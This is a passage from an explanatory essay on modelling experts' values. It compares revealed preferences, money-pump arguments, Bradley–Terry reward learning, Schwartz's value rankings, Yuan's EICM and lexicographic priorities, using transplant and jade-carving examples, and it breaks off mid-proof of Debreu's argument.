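This hides the difference between indifference and being unable to compare two options, which matters in hard cases. Suppose the doctor cannot say whether P or Q has the stronger claim. If she is indifferent, one extra month of life for P should make her favour P. If she still cannot say, she has what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a preferential gap, where she neither prefers one option nor finds them equally good. They cite experiments in which people have such gaps. Her records would not distinguish a gap from indifference, because they would show only which patient got a kidney.

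Choices also depend on beliefs. A doctor who picks P because a laboratory mixed up two files has not revealed a preference for the patient who actually got the kidney. Critics conclude that economists have to appeal to mental states. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that economists need to do so only in a limited way, to describe the options the person should count as choosing between, and can still understand preference itself as behavioural. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue instead that preferences are real phenomena, like the unobservable entities of physics. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues against the theory's recent revival.

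The behavioural reading may be enough for a modeller who only wants to predict an expert's decisions. But on that reading, "she chose P because she prefers P" only restates the pattern in her choices, which isn't enough for anyone who wants to know what the doctor values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice.

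### Paying for what you already have

The best-known argument that an expert's preferences should be transitive is that an exploiter can turn anyone whose preferences run in a circle into a "money pump". Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) begins with a candidate who is offered a full professorship at $5,000 in 1955. He prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, because the prestige matters more to him than the small difference in pay. For the same reason, he prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because that difference in pay is large. The dean charges him $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant post, $20 to swap that for the associate post, and $20 to swap back to the full professorship, so he ends up with the post he started with and $60 less.

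The main reply is that he could see this coming. If he knows about all three swaps in advance, he can reason backwards:

1. He would accept the third swap, since he prefers the full professorship to the associate post even after paying.
2. Accepting the second swap therefore means ending up with the full professorship and less money. He would rather stop at the assistant post.
3. So he accepts the first swap and refuses the second. He has paid once, for a post he prefers to the original.

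Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, calls this the foresight response and proposes a modified pump to overcome it. Gustafsson also accepts that foresight blocks the standard version, and he changes the order of the offers. The dean now begins by asking for $20, in return for which the candidate keeps the full professorship and gets no further offers. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, and if he refuses that, the assistant post. The candidate knows that at the last offer he would take the assistant post over the full professorship, so he would accept the associate post at the second offer. Refusing to pay would therefore make him an associate professor, and he would rather be a full professor with $20 less. He pays, although he could have kept the full professorship for nothing by refusing all three offers.

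He would escape if he resolved beforehand to refuse everything and stuck to it. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts that nobody can exploit such a resolute chooser, but denies that rationality requires people to be resolute. It also questions whether being open to exploitation proves that someone is irrational. The case for completeness is even weaker. Gustafsson also gives a money pump argument for it, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report Elliott Thornley's reply that a person with gaps in his preferences can avoid losses by never accepting an option he likes less than one he turned down earlier.

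Even a perfect money-pump argument would only show what an expert's preferences ought to be like. A hospital could still have cyclic preferences, repeatedly switching among three suppliers and wasting money on retraining its staff each time. Such cycles don't always come from carelessness, since a consistently applied rule can produce them.

### Preferences with noise

People change their answers when a kidney case is repeated, so a model of their preferences needs some randomness. In a random utility model, a doctor's utility for each patient has a fixed part and a part that varies from one occasion to the next. Each time, she picks the patient with the highest total.

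With one convenient choice for the random part, this gives the Bradley–Terry model for pairs. The chance that she chooses A over B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))),

where u is the fixed part. If the two utilities are equal the chance is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as A pulls ahead.

Suppose the doctor's utility is the life years a patient would gain plus half the years the patient has waited. P then scores 10 + 0.5 = 10.5, R scores 8 + 1.5 = 9.5, and Q scores 6 + 2.5 = 8.5.

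| Pair | Difference in utility | Chance of choosing the first |
|---|---|---|
| P and R | 1 | 73% |
| R and Q | 1 | 73% |
| P and Q | 2 | 88% |

In this model, how often she chooses each patient depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores, so the modeller can estimate the gaps without asking her about gambles. The model can also be tested. The odds of choosing P over R are about 2.7 to 1, as are the odds of choosing R over Q, so the odds of choosing P over Q must be the product, about 7.4 to 1. If she chose P over Q only 60% of the time, no set of scores would fit all three odds.

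A researcher needs repeated answers to show that an expert's preference is circular, because one circular set can arise by chance. If the expert judges the three pairs independently, there is about a 13% chance that her answers will be circular even though her underlying scores are orderly.

The formula extends to more than two options by making the chance of each proportional to exp(u). With all three patients available, the doctor picks P 67% of the time, R 24% and Q 9%. P is still 2.7 times as likely as R, because in this model a third option never changes the odds between the first two. This can give implausible results when options are alike. If a second patient exactly like P joins a choice between P and R, R's chance falls from 27% to 16%, although the doctor presumably still faces the same question of whether to favour the longer life or the longer wait. Other random utility models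 avoid this by allowing the random parts for similar patients to be correlated. For choices between two patients, the exact distribution of the noise hardly matters. With normally distributed noise, scaled to give 73% for P over R, the chance of P over Q is 89% instead of 88%.

### From comparisons to a reward function

AI developers use the same formula to infer scores from choices. They collect people's comparisons and adjust a reward model, which gives each answer or action a score, until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. If our doctor chose P over R in 73 cases out of 100, the best-fitting difference in score is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or almost exactly 1.

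The choice of comparisons limits what a developer can learn this way. Moving from P to R, or from R to Q, gives up two life years for two years of waiting, so a difference of 1 shows only that a life year is worth 0.5 more than a year of waiting. Weights of 1 and 0.5 fit, and so do 3 and 2.5. To tell these apart, the developer needs a fourth patient whose comparison with the others doesn't trade life years for years of waiting one for one.

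Learning a reward function from someone's preferences also requires an assumption about what people compare when they judge two courses of action. Most researchers assume that people compare the sum of the rewards in each, called the partial return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people instead compare how good the decisions were, as measured by regret. The regret at each step is the highest Q available minus the Q of the action taken, and these are added up over all the steps. The chance that someone prefers one course of action then depends on how much less regret it has than the other.

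The two assumptions can give opposite answers. In the earlier example, treating a patient had a reward of −1 and a Q of 2.6, waiting had a reward of 0 and a Q of 1.8, and recovery at the next step had a reward of 5. Suppose an expert reviews two colleagues' cases. One colleague treated a patient, who did not recover. The other waited, and the patient recovered.

- By partial return, the first case scores −1 and the second scores 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The expert should prefer the second case with a probability of over 99%.
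- By regret, the first colleague made the better decision and has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 0.8. The expert should prefer the first case with a probability of 69%.

If the expert judges decisions but the developer assumes she judges results, he will misread her. To explain her preference for the first case, he would have to conclude that she values giving the treatment more than she values recovery.

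Knox and colleagues tested the two assumptions with a simple computer game. They recruited people online, taught them to steer a delivery van round a grid for profit, and asked each of them to compare 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The regret model predicted these better, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. On a typical comparison, that means giving the actual answer a probability of roughly 57%, 54% and 50%, so neither model was impressive. Participants could also answer "same", which limits how well either model can score. When the researchers learned a reward function from about 90 comparisons or fewer, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often, but with about 180 or more, both models always produced it.

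Knox and colleagues also proved that some comparisons of results would be inadequate even in unlimited numbers. Imagine a safe treatment that scores 0 and a risky one with an even chance of scoring −10 or some positive number *w*. The risky treatment is better on average only if *w* is more than 10. Someone who compares results without error ranks the good result first, the safe one second and the bad one last, whether *w* is 9 or 11. Her comparisons therefore cannot show which treatment is better by her own values, a long-known problem with ordinal utilities. Someone who compares decisions without error ranks both results of the risky treatment above the safe one if *w* is 11, and below it if *w* is 9. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons of decisions always identify the best policies.

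Another gap appears in tasks that can end early. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change how routes of equal length compare, but it can change how routes of different lengths compare. For example, a van maximizes its reward by reaching its destination quickly if it loses a dollar per step, but by never arriving if it gains a dollar per step.

The regret model relies on people being able to recognise a good decision. Knox and colleagues expect this to be less true of people with less expertise, so the model suits experts well. A senior surgeon reviewing a colleague's operation probably judges the decisions, while the patient's family may judge the result. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can make either kind of comparison, depending on their training and on how they are asked. Which model is right may therefore depend on the wording of the question.

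### Are preferences basic?

A review of 94 papers by Smart and colleagues showed that most research on AI alignment treats preferences as the thing to learn. Of these papers, 87% used utility maximisation, which is unsurprising because the standard training methods include it. Smart and colleagues classified 53% as treating values as static, but that figure deserves little weight because the readers agreed with each other on that question only about half the time. They agreed about 85% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles.

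One objection to this practice is that people often don't have a preference until someone asks for it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of evidence for this, much of it from the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues. People like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the probabilities are identical. Their answers also depend on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. In classic experiments, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people a bet with a good chance of a small prize and another with a small chance of a large one. Many chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second, and it isn't obvious that either ranking is their real preference.

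Experts may be less prone to this, at least in familiar cases. According to research that Kanwal and Tran cite, making a choice changes people's later preferences mostly when the original ones were weak or uncertain. A surgeon's preferences about an operation she has performed 500 times are probably strong and settled. A defender of preferences can add that people may construct the same preference every time. A doctor who works out the same ranking afresh each morning is as predictable as one who remembers it. This reply is weakest for unusual cases, where modellers most need to know what the expert values.

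Preferences are also a poor model of inner conflict. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, describes a task in which children point to a tray of five treats or a tray of two, knowing that they will get the other tray. Three-year-olds often point to the five treats. A researcher who inferred their preferences from their choices would conclude that they wanted fewer treats. Adults can be conflicted too, like the addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. A doctor who keeps ordering scans she thinks are unnecessary, and wishes she could stop, has a milder form of the same conflict.

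Economists address some of these cases by assuming that people rank menus of options as well as the options themselves. If the doctor asks the hospital to remove the button that orders a scan with one click, she prefers the shorter menu, and her request reveals that preference just as any other choice would. But if she never gets the chance to have the button removed, her records contain only the scans.

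The most important objection for experts is that preferences leave out reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it conveys only that one thing is better than another. Words such as "health", "honesty" and "beauty" are "thick" because they describe something as well as praising it. Suppose two doctors both prefer to send the elderly patient home rather than operate on his hip. One fears that a long hospital stay would make the patient lose his independence, and the other fears the anaesthetic. If a surgeon then offers to operate under local anaesthetic, the second doctor may change her mind, but the first has no reason to.

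Sotala takes a similar case from American law. Landowners traditionally owned everything above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, this would have let them sue every airline that flew over. Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. Sotala suggests that the change seemed acceptable because it took little from landowners and made air travel possible. Someone who knew that people preferred unlimited to limited ownership, but not why, could not have worked out that the change would be acceptable.

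Defenders can reply that a utility function need not ignore reasons. It can combine separate judgements about values such as helpfulness and honesty, just as our kidney formula combines life years and waiting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this reply has considerable merit but have two doubts. First, it assumes that people can always trade one value against another at some rate. Someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom may have no such rate. Second, many values are not simple features of an option. To judge whether an action was helpful, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do and then whether the action helped. Defenders who reply this way also give up the claim that preferences are basic, since the separate judgements now produce them.

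The first doubt is easier to answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a modeller can give each option a range of utilities instead of a single number. If P's utility lies between 9 and 12 and Q's between 7 and 10, the ranges overlap and the model can leave the choice open. It can still rank P above a patient whose range is 4 to 6. They also concede that reward and utility functions are useful partly because they are compact. A list of someone's comparisons would take up far more space and offer little guidance in a new case.

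They also accept that people are often willing to trade their values off within a particular task, and that a utility function may work well in those cases. Much expert work involves such trade-offs. A transplant service that allocates kidneys by a published points formula has already decided how many years of waiting offset a lost life year, so a utility function describes its decisions almost exactly. But the same service may have no formula for deciding whether to spend its next grant on more transplants or on better care for the dying.

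## What does it mean to say that an expert's values are stable cognitive priorities?

On the priority account, a transplant doctor's values are what she regularly attends to and puts first. Suppose her first priority is fairness to people who have been waiting. She will probably give the kidney to Q, who has waited five years, and object if a colleague slips a friend into a full clinic ahead of everyone else. Nobody could predict her objection from her ranking of P, R and Q, because the clinic involves none of them.

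Researchers have developed this idea in at least three ways. Psychologists study how people rank their general goals, some AI researchers look for lasting patterns of attention, and in Yuan's EICM, priorities arise from conflicts between professional commitments. The meaning of "stable" differs among these approaches, and little of the evidence comes from experts.

### Goals in order of importance

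Schwartz's theory, the one psychologists use most, treats values as broad goals. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, describe the original version, which puts nine of its ten types of value into four groups:

- Openness to change covers self-direction and stimulation.
- Conservation covers conformity, tradition and security.
- Self-enhancement covers power and achievement.
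- Self-transcendence covers benevolence, which is concern for people close to you, and universalism, which is concern for everyone and for nature.

The tenth type, hedonism, sits between openness to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz arranges the types in a circle, where openness to change is opposite conservation and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. People who rank one type highly tend to rank the types across the circle low. According to the theory, no act can promote values on opposite sides of the circle. A surgeon deciding between an exciting new technique and a safe old one has to give up some excitement or some safety.

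The order of a person's values matters because people who rate values one at a time call most of them somewhat or very important. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, therefore showed each participant 21 lists of five values and asked which value on each list was the most important and which was the least. The result ranks goals, whereas a preference ordering ranks options, so the same ranking can bear on decisions about a kidney, a clinic list and a vote.

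A goal can matter in every part of someone's life without guiding everything she does. In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) therefore separate value traits from value states. A trait, which Schwartz's theory treats as stable, is how important a goal is to someone in general. A state is how important it is to her in what she is doing right now. To measure states, they asked 374 people seven times a day for a week what they had been doing in the last 15 minutes and how much each of nine values had mattered. On their view, a doctor who ranks caring highly is especially sensitive to situations that call for it, though she isn't caring at every moment.

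### How long a ranking lasts

Leijen and colleagues followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. They compared how each person ordered nine values in those two years, using a correlation that is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.61 and the median was 0.70. With nine values, a correlation of 0.70 means that a typical value moved about two places, so a person's leading value in 2008 could easily have come third in 2020. The correlation was below 0.47 for a quarter of the people and above 0.84 for another quarter.

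The researchers also took one value at a time and checked whether the people who ranked it highest in one survey still did so in another. This correlation averaged 0.53 between neighbouring surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 between the first and the last, which were twelve years apart. If the 0.53 had reflected only real changes in people's values, and those changes had accumulated, the correlation would have fallen close to zero over the six steps from the first survey to the last. Much of the inconsistency probably came from careless answers, vague questions or passing moods, while the underlying ranking moved slowly.

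Most experts have spent many years in their profession, so their value rankings should be relatively stable, because rankings seem to become more stable with age. In the Dutch study, the average correlation for a person's whole ranking was 0.48 among Millennials and 0.64 among baby boomers, though it was slightly lower in the oldest generation than among baby boomers. The German data in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* go back to 1990, when the participants were 21 on average. For three of Schwartz's four groups of values, the correlation between consecutive surveys rose from 0.43–0.55 at the start to 0.64–0.72 at the end, when the participants were in their forties.

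The values people care about most are also more stable than their other values. Lake and colleagues surveyed 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart, and the correlation between the two surveys averaged 0.55 for a single value. Around the 80th percentile of importance, it was 0.77, about as high as for personality traits such as sociability or anxiety. Around the 20th percentile, it was only about 0.35. This fits the priority account, which depends more on the stability of the leading considerations than on that of the minor ones.

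One exception was caring for people close to you, which was no more stable among those who ranked it highly, with a correlation of 0.50 at both percentiles. Lake and colleagues suggest that social norms push everyone to behave caringly, however they rank it. Medicine and law also have strong norms, so a doctor's steady attention to consent might come more from her profession's rules than from her own priorities.

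In *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values*, acquaintances' rankings of a person's values were no less stable over three years than the person's own reports. This reduces the concern that people describe themselves as steadier than they are.

But all of these figures concern stability over time. A questionnaire about life in general can't show whether a doctor ranks her values the same way on the ward and on the purchasing committee. *Stable or Dynamic Value Importance?* (Howes and Gifford, 2009) came closer to testing this, using a questionnaire sent to 276 residents about a realistic conflict of values over an environmental issue. It found that judgements of a value's importance varied with the situation. So a ranking that stays stable in questionnaires for twelve years may still change from one case to the next.

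### From a ranking to behaviour

A stable ranking of values is of little use to a modeller unless it is related to what people do. *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* (Lee, Bardi and colleagues) reports that research has usually found only weak to moderate links between values and behaviour, but argues that the link is stronger among people who consider the value highly important. *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?* (Lake, Sneddon and colleagues) found that this pattern still held one and two years later. For tradition, the correlation with behaviour a year later was 0.63 near the top of the importance scale and 0.22 near the bottom, according to the team's paper on stability.

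Some values show up in behaviour more than others. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) found that stimulation and tradition were strongly linked to the behaviour that expresses them, while security, conformity, achievement and benevolence were only marginally linked to theirs. This suggests that values may be poor predictors of what doctors or judges do, since benevolence and conformity to rules are presumably more relevant to their work than stimulation is.

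Limited evidence suggests that values shape narrower opinions more than those opinions shape values. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) compares these two effects for attitudes to subjects such as marriage and income equality. Values generally seemed to have the stronger influence, although the effects were small because both values and attitudes changed little.

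Many of these studies look at how often people do something over months or a year. A single decision is harder to predict because it also depends on cues in the situation. The goals are also so broad that two doctors could both put benevolence first and still disagree about whether an elderly patient should have a hip operation. To explain their disagreement, a researcher needs priorities more specific to medicine.

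### Priorities that come out of conflict

Yuan's EICM concerns professional priorities of this kind and where they come from. It has four steps, which we can follow with the hip patient:

1. The constraints, written *C*, are the conditions of the case, such as physical limits, rules, missing information and scarce resources. Here they include the patient's frailty, his pain and a shortage of beds.
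2. The expert also has identity commitments, written *I*, which are fairly stable professional, cultural, ethical or intellectual commitments. Our doctor is committed to relieving pain and to keeping her patients independent. In this case she can't fully honour both, and Yuan calls the resulting conflict a tension: T = f(C, I).
3. The tension settles into values: V = g(T). The doctor has faced this conflict many times and has come to put independence first.
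4. The values produce an action: A = h(V). She sends the patient home.

Together, the steps give A = h(g(f(C, I))). Yuan doesn't specify the functions f, g and h, so nobody can yet calculate an expert's decision from the formula.

Tension is the most distinctive part of the model. Yuan distinguishes it from uncertainty because two equally uncertain situations can trouble an expert in different ways. Our doctor might know exactly what surgery would do for her patient and still feel torn. Yuan also uses tension to explain why equally well-informed experts disagree. They have different commitments, so the same facts mean different things to them. A reward or preference model could represent such a disagreement with different numbers or rankings, but would usually take those as given. The EICM is more ambitious because it is meant to explain how the priorities arose.

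### Two imaginary jade carvers

Yuan illustrates the model with jade carving, in which the carver must adapt to whatever the stone turns out to contain. A stone can have no crack, a mild crack or a severe crack. Its colour is uniform or banded, and its shape is regular or irregular, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 kinds of stone. The carver chooses among six actions: remove a defect, follow a natural feature, normalise the shape, preserve the shape, carve densely or carve minimally.

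Yuan then constructed two personas. The design-driven carver prefers to follow the material and change it little, and the craft-driven carver prefers control, completeness and technical precision. Given an irregular stone with bands of colour and a severe crack, the design-driven carver sees the crack as a natural feature and the bands as material for a story. The craft-driven carver sees the crack as a structural defect and the irregular shape as a problem to correct.

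The personas interpreted 10 of the 12 stones differently. Yuan also compared the sequences of actions they chose, which differed at 68% of the steps on average. The difference in how often each persona used each action overall was 0.74, on a scale where 0 means no difference.

No experts took part, so these numbers describe personas that Yuan built, and they differ because Yuan gave the personas different orientations. Yuan presents the illustration as a computational demonstration and "not as empirical validation". It shows that someone can turn the framework into a working model in which two carvers treat the same stone differently, but a model with two reward functions could also do this.

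The illustration also never shows a conflict between commitments settling into a value, which is the part of the EICM that most needs illustrating. In the equations, tension depends on the constraints, so it should vary from stone to stone. In the illustration, each persona has one fixed "tension structure" for all 12 stones, so the structure is more like a set of commitments. The personas' descriptions also list what each carver already prioritises.

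Yuan also acknowledges that commitments and tensions are hard to formalise, that the model covers how experts reason together in less detail than how they reason alone, and that there is no standard procedure yet for extracting tensions from interviews or records of decisions. This last limit is serious because it leaves the priority account open to the charge of circularity.

### What stays the same?

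A problem with the equation A = h(V) is that the situation can affect the action only by changing *V*. If *V* is the same in every situation, the action is too, so a doctor who sends one patient home would send every patient home, whatever is wrong with them.

Suppose instead that *V* changes with the situation, as V = g(f(C, I)) allows. The doctor can now treat different patients differently, but *V* has to take at least as many forms as there are actions she takes. A carver who used all six of Yuan's actions would need at least six versions of his values to deal with 12 stones. Yuan describes values as "relatively stable", and this could mean several things:

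- The first priority might stay the same while the lesser ones move. This seems closest to what most people mean by a doctor's values, but the equations don't include it.
- The commitments might be the stable part, along with the functions f and g. In that case, what lasts is something other than what Yuan calls values.
- *V* might be a complete rule for what to do in each situation. But that is a policy, and saying that a doctor follows her policy doesn't explain her decisions.

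A simple repair is to let the action depend directly on the situation as well as on the values, by writing A = h(V, C). The carvers can then keep the same values for every stone and still act differently on different stones. The actions in this example come from Yuan's list and fit how the paper describes the two personas.

| Carver's fixed priority | Severe crack, regular shape | No crack, irregular shape |
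|---|---|---|
| Follow the material | Follow the feature | Preserve the shape |
| Control the material | Remove the defect | Normalise the shape |

Yuan already writes the course of action in the carver example as π(S, φ(C, T)), where π is the policy, φ is the carver's interpretation of the stone, and *S*, the state of the stone, is a separate input to the policy. So the repair only makes the general equations match the example.

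The repaired equation also makes the EICM easier to test, because with *V* held fixed, the same priorities have to fit a doctor's decisions about many different patients. The model could fit any set of decisions if *V* were free to change with every case. But fixing *V* also makes the EICM look more like the reward account, in which the reward function stays fixed while the states change.

The equation V = g(T) also leaves out time. Yuan writes that values emerge as experts settle conflicts repeatedly, but the equation contains only the present tension. *V* could instead depend on every conflict the expert has settled so far. Suppose the strength of a priority is the proportion of past conflicts in which the expert chose it. If a young doctor chose independence in 8 of her first 10 conflicts and then decides against it once, its strength drops from 80% to 73%. If a senior doctor chose it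 in 400 of 500 and then decides against it once, its strength drops by less than a fifth of a percentage point. A priority like this would become steadier with experience, much as the Dutch and German surveys suggest that people's values do up to middle age. But the surveys don't show that settling conflicts is the reason, since people's lives also become more settled in other ways.

### Values as patterns of attention

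If an expert's priorities govern what she attends to, a researcher could ask her what she attends to instead of inferring it from her decisions. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) developed an interview for this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, but they tried it on the general public.

Klingefjord and colleagues start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are criteria people use in choosing that are "not merely instrumental". When choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, you might check that it's open and that it's quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Being open is just a practical requirement, but quietness reflects something you care about in friendship. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of non-instrumental criteria that someone often attends to together in a certain kind of choice.

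This definition is more exact than a word such as "honesty". One person who values honesty might attend to how strong the evidence is for what she says, another to how the listener could misunderstand, and a third to whether the words feel true to him. Three doctors giving a patient the same bad news could each be honest in one of these ways and have very different conversations.

To try out the method, the researchers recruited 500 people who were representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. The participants considered how a chatbot such as ChatGPT should respond to one of three messages. In the first, a Christian girl is considering an abortion. In the second, a parent has a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. The third asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The study then had two stages:

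1. A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what to attend to when answering. If someone gave a slogan, it asked what good thing lay behind the slogan, or about a time when the person had lived by it. It then wrote a "values card" listing what the person attended to, which he or she could edit. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.
2. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person in the story had become wiser. "Wiser" meant that the new value clarified what had mattered in the old one, or balanced it with something else important. If most participants agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one.

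After merging duplicates, the researchers had a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. When participants saw where their own value had ended up, 89% thought its position was fair.

The researchers then looked for signs of expertise. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, participants mentioned having had or considered one. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value in these conversations, appearing in 22% of them, or about 13. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, which scores a value highly if people judge it wiser than other high-scoring values. As they counted more participants' judgements, Informed Autonomy rose to the top of this ranking. In a ranking by direct votes, it slipped slightly.

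Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that the method can bring out experts' values without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are. That would be very useful, but the evidence here is weak. It concerns one value on one question, and most of the people with relevant experience expressed some other value. Their expertise also came from lived experience, which differs from the trained judgement of a doctor or a judge.

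It is also unclear whether the interviews uncovered people's values or helped create them. Some participants who began with a religious objection to abortion ended up attending to whether the girl could consult trusted mentors with more life experience. Many said they left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them, but they may have accepted an attractive suggestion from a fluent chatbot rather than discovered something about themselves. We can't tell which happened, because nobody observed what the participants attended to in choices of their own. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 could have influenced the judgements about wisdom too, since it wrote the stories on which they were based.

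Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether the values carried over to other situations by mixing cards from all three topics and asking participants which ones applied to their own topic. Participants picked cards from their own topic 38.2% of the time and cards from other topics 38.3% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign that the values generalise. But the software had selected cards close to the participant's own value, regardless of topic, so the test was rather easy. The result also shows only that people approve of a value in several settings, whereas cross-context stability requires one person to keep giving it the same rank.

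Klingefjord and colleagues consider values "highly contextual" and don't expect them to keep the same rank everywhere. Each arrow in the graph applies only to a certain context, such as advising someone in distress. On their view, a doctor could rightly attend to one thing when breaking bad news and to another when allocating beds. The connection between a kind of situation and what she attends to in it stays the same. This is a weaker kind of stability than Schwartz's, and it helps less with an unfamiliar case, because someone first has to decide which familiar situation the new one resembles.

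### Which priorities deserve the name?

Edelman, Lowe and Klingefjord later joined Zhi-Xuan and many others in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a broader argument for what they call thick models of value. They object both to bare preferences and to values written as plain text, such as an instruction to be helpful. A student might ask an AI system with that instruction for the answers to a take-home exam. The system could give the answers, refuse, or explain only the ideas, and the word "helpful" fits all three. Edelman and colleagues want models that record how values support each other, for example that someone looks after her health so that she can be there for her children.

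Their paper describes four ways of deciding what counts as a value, which theorists often combine:

- One can restrict what values are about, for example by leaving out criteria that are only a means to something else.
- One can require a connection to real practice, such as having come from struggling with actual moral situations.
- One can check whether a consideration stays useful across many people and circumstances, as honesty tends to.
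- One can ask whether a new value improves on an old one, for example by correcting something that the old one overlooked.

These tests matter for experts because some strong and lasting priorities fail them. If a doctor always thinks first about avoiding lawsuits, that is one of her values in the broad sense, but probably not by Klingefjord and colleagues' definition, because she doesn't think avoiding lawsuits is part of living well. Schwartz's theory is more permissive and counts power over people and resources as a basic value.

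The stricter definition suits a hospital that wants a system to learn good judgement from her. But applying it also takes judgement, so two hospitals could apply it differently. Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. The moral graph is one of their main examples, but the paper on it shares several authors with theirs, so it gives them little independent support.

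### Patent examiners under pressure

*Bending Without Breaking* (2026), a study of Chinese patent examiners, has much better evidence about working experts. Under the Made in China 2025 policy, the government pressured examiners to favour domestic inventions in strategic industries, which conflicted with their professional values. The researchers interviewed 27 examiners and analysed nearly a million patents that 10,304 examiners had reviewed.

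The examiners saw their values as a hierarchy, with fairness of judgement at the top. They considered fairness part of who they were, and ranked diligence in examining the details of an application lower. Under pressure, they tried to protect fairness and let diligence slip, as we would expect from the priority account. This resembles a tension in Yuan's sense, between a professional commitment and an official demand. It may also explain why earlier research disagreed about whether professionals defend their values under pressure, since the answer could depend on how highly they rank the value.

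Attention also seems to have mattered. Examiners who dealt with foreign examiners and experienced patent agents compromised their diligence less, and the researchers think these contacts kept the examiners' attention on the details where diligence matters. If so, what an expert attends to depends partly on the people she works with, and a model that includes only her priorities would leave this out.

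One reason for caution is that the hierarchy rests on what the examiners said about themselves. Putting fairness first is flattering, and saying that they stayed fair but had less time for detail is a natural way to describe giving in. The analysis of patents gives some reason to doubt that they stayed fair, because the loss of diligence also undermined fairness. An examiner who checks an application less thoroughly is presumably more likely to judge it wrongly, even if she means to be impartial.

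This result is hard to explain with a simple version of the priority account. If fairness had completely governed the examiners' decisions, they would have protected diligence because fairness depends on it. Perhaps they didn't notice this connection, or noticed it but had no better way to satisfy the government. Either way, an examiner who wants to protect fairness needs to know how much it depends on diligence, and a ranking of the two values doesn't include that information.

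## Can priorities be written as a formal model, and how does it differ from a utility function?

The simplest formal model of priorities is a lexicographic rule, in which the expert decides by the most important consideration and turns to the next only if the first does not settle the matter. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and use the second only where the first letters match. Whether such a rule differs from a utility function depends on details such as whether the considerations are yes/no questions or quantities, and whether the expert ignores small differences.

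### Strict order and large weights

Suppose a doctor compares treatments by asking first whether the patient will keep his sight, then whether he will be able to walk, and then whether he will be free of pain. A modeller can reproduce her choices with a utility function that gives 4 points for sight, 2 for walking and 1 for freedom from pain. A treatment that saves only his sight scores 4, so it beats one that leaves him blind but able to walk and free of pain, which scores 3. The function matches her choices because each weight is larger than the sum of the lower weights.

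A utility function with fixed weights can fail to match strict priorities when the results are uncertain. Suppose one treatment offers only a 10% chance of saving the patient's sight, and another is certain to let him walk. With weights of 4 for sight and 2 for walking, the expected scores are 0.4 and 2, so the utility function favours the second treatment. A doctor with truly strict priorities, which probably few doctors have, compares the chances of saving his sight first and chooses the 10%. Raising the weight for sight to 100 would fix this case, but not one with a 1% chance. Her preferences break the continuity condition that both the reward and the utility theorems require, because she prefers any chance of saving his sight, however small, to the certainty that he will walk.

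Quantities need larger weights than yes/no questions do, because one step on a higher consideration has to outweigh the full range of everything below it. If each consideration has three grades, weights of 9, 3 and 1 work. Finer measurement requires a more extreme ratio between the weights. If a transplant doctor puts life years strictly before waiting time, waits run up to ten years, and she measures both in whole days, one day of life has to outweigh 3,650 days of waiting. If she measures both in hours, one hour of life has to outweigh 87,600 hours of waiting.

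If both quantities can take any value at all, no utility function works. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed this out in 1954, and the argument is short:

1. Take patients who would gain exactly 8 life years. One who has waited 5 years ranks above one who has waited 1 year, so the first must get a higher number. Between the two numbers lies an interval.
2. The same goes for every other possible amount of life years, so each amount has its own interval.
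3. The intervals cannot overlap. A patient who would gain slightly more than 8 life years ranks above everyone who would gain 8, so the whole of that patient's interval lies higher.
4. Every interval contains at least one fraction, and separate intervals contain different fractions. There would therefore have to be at least as many fractions as there are possible amounts of life years.
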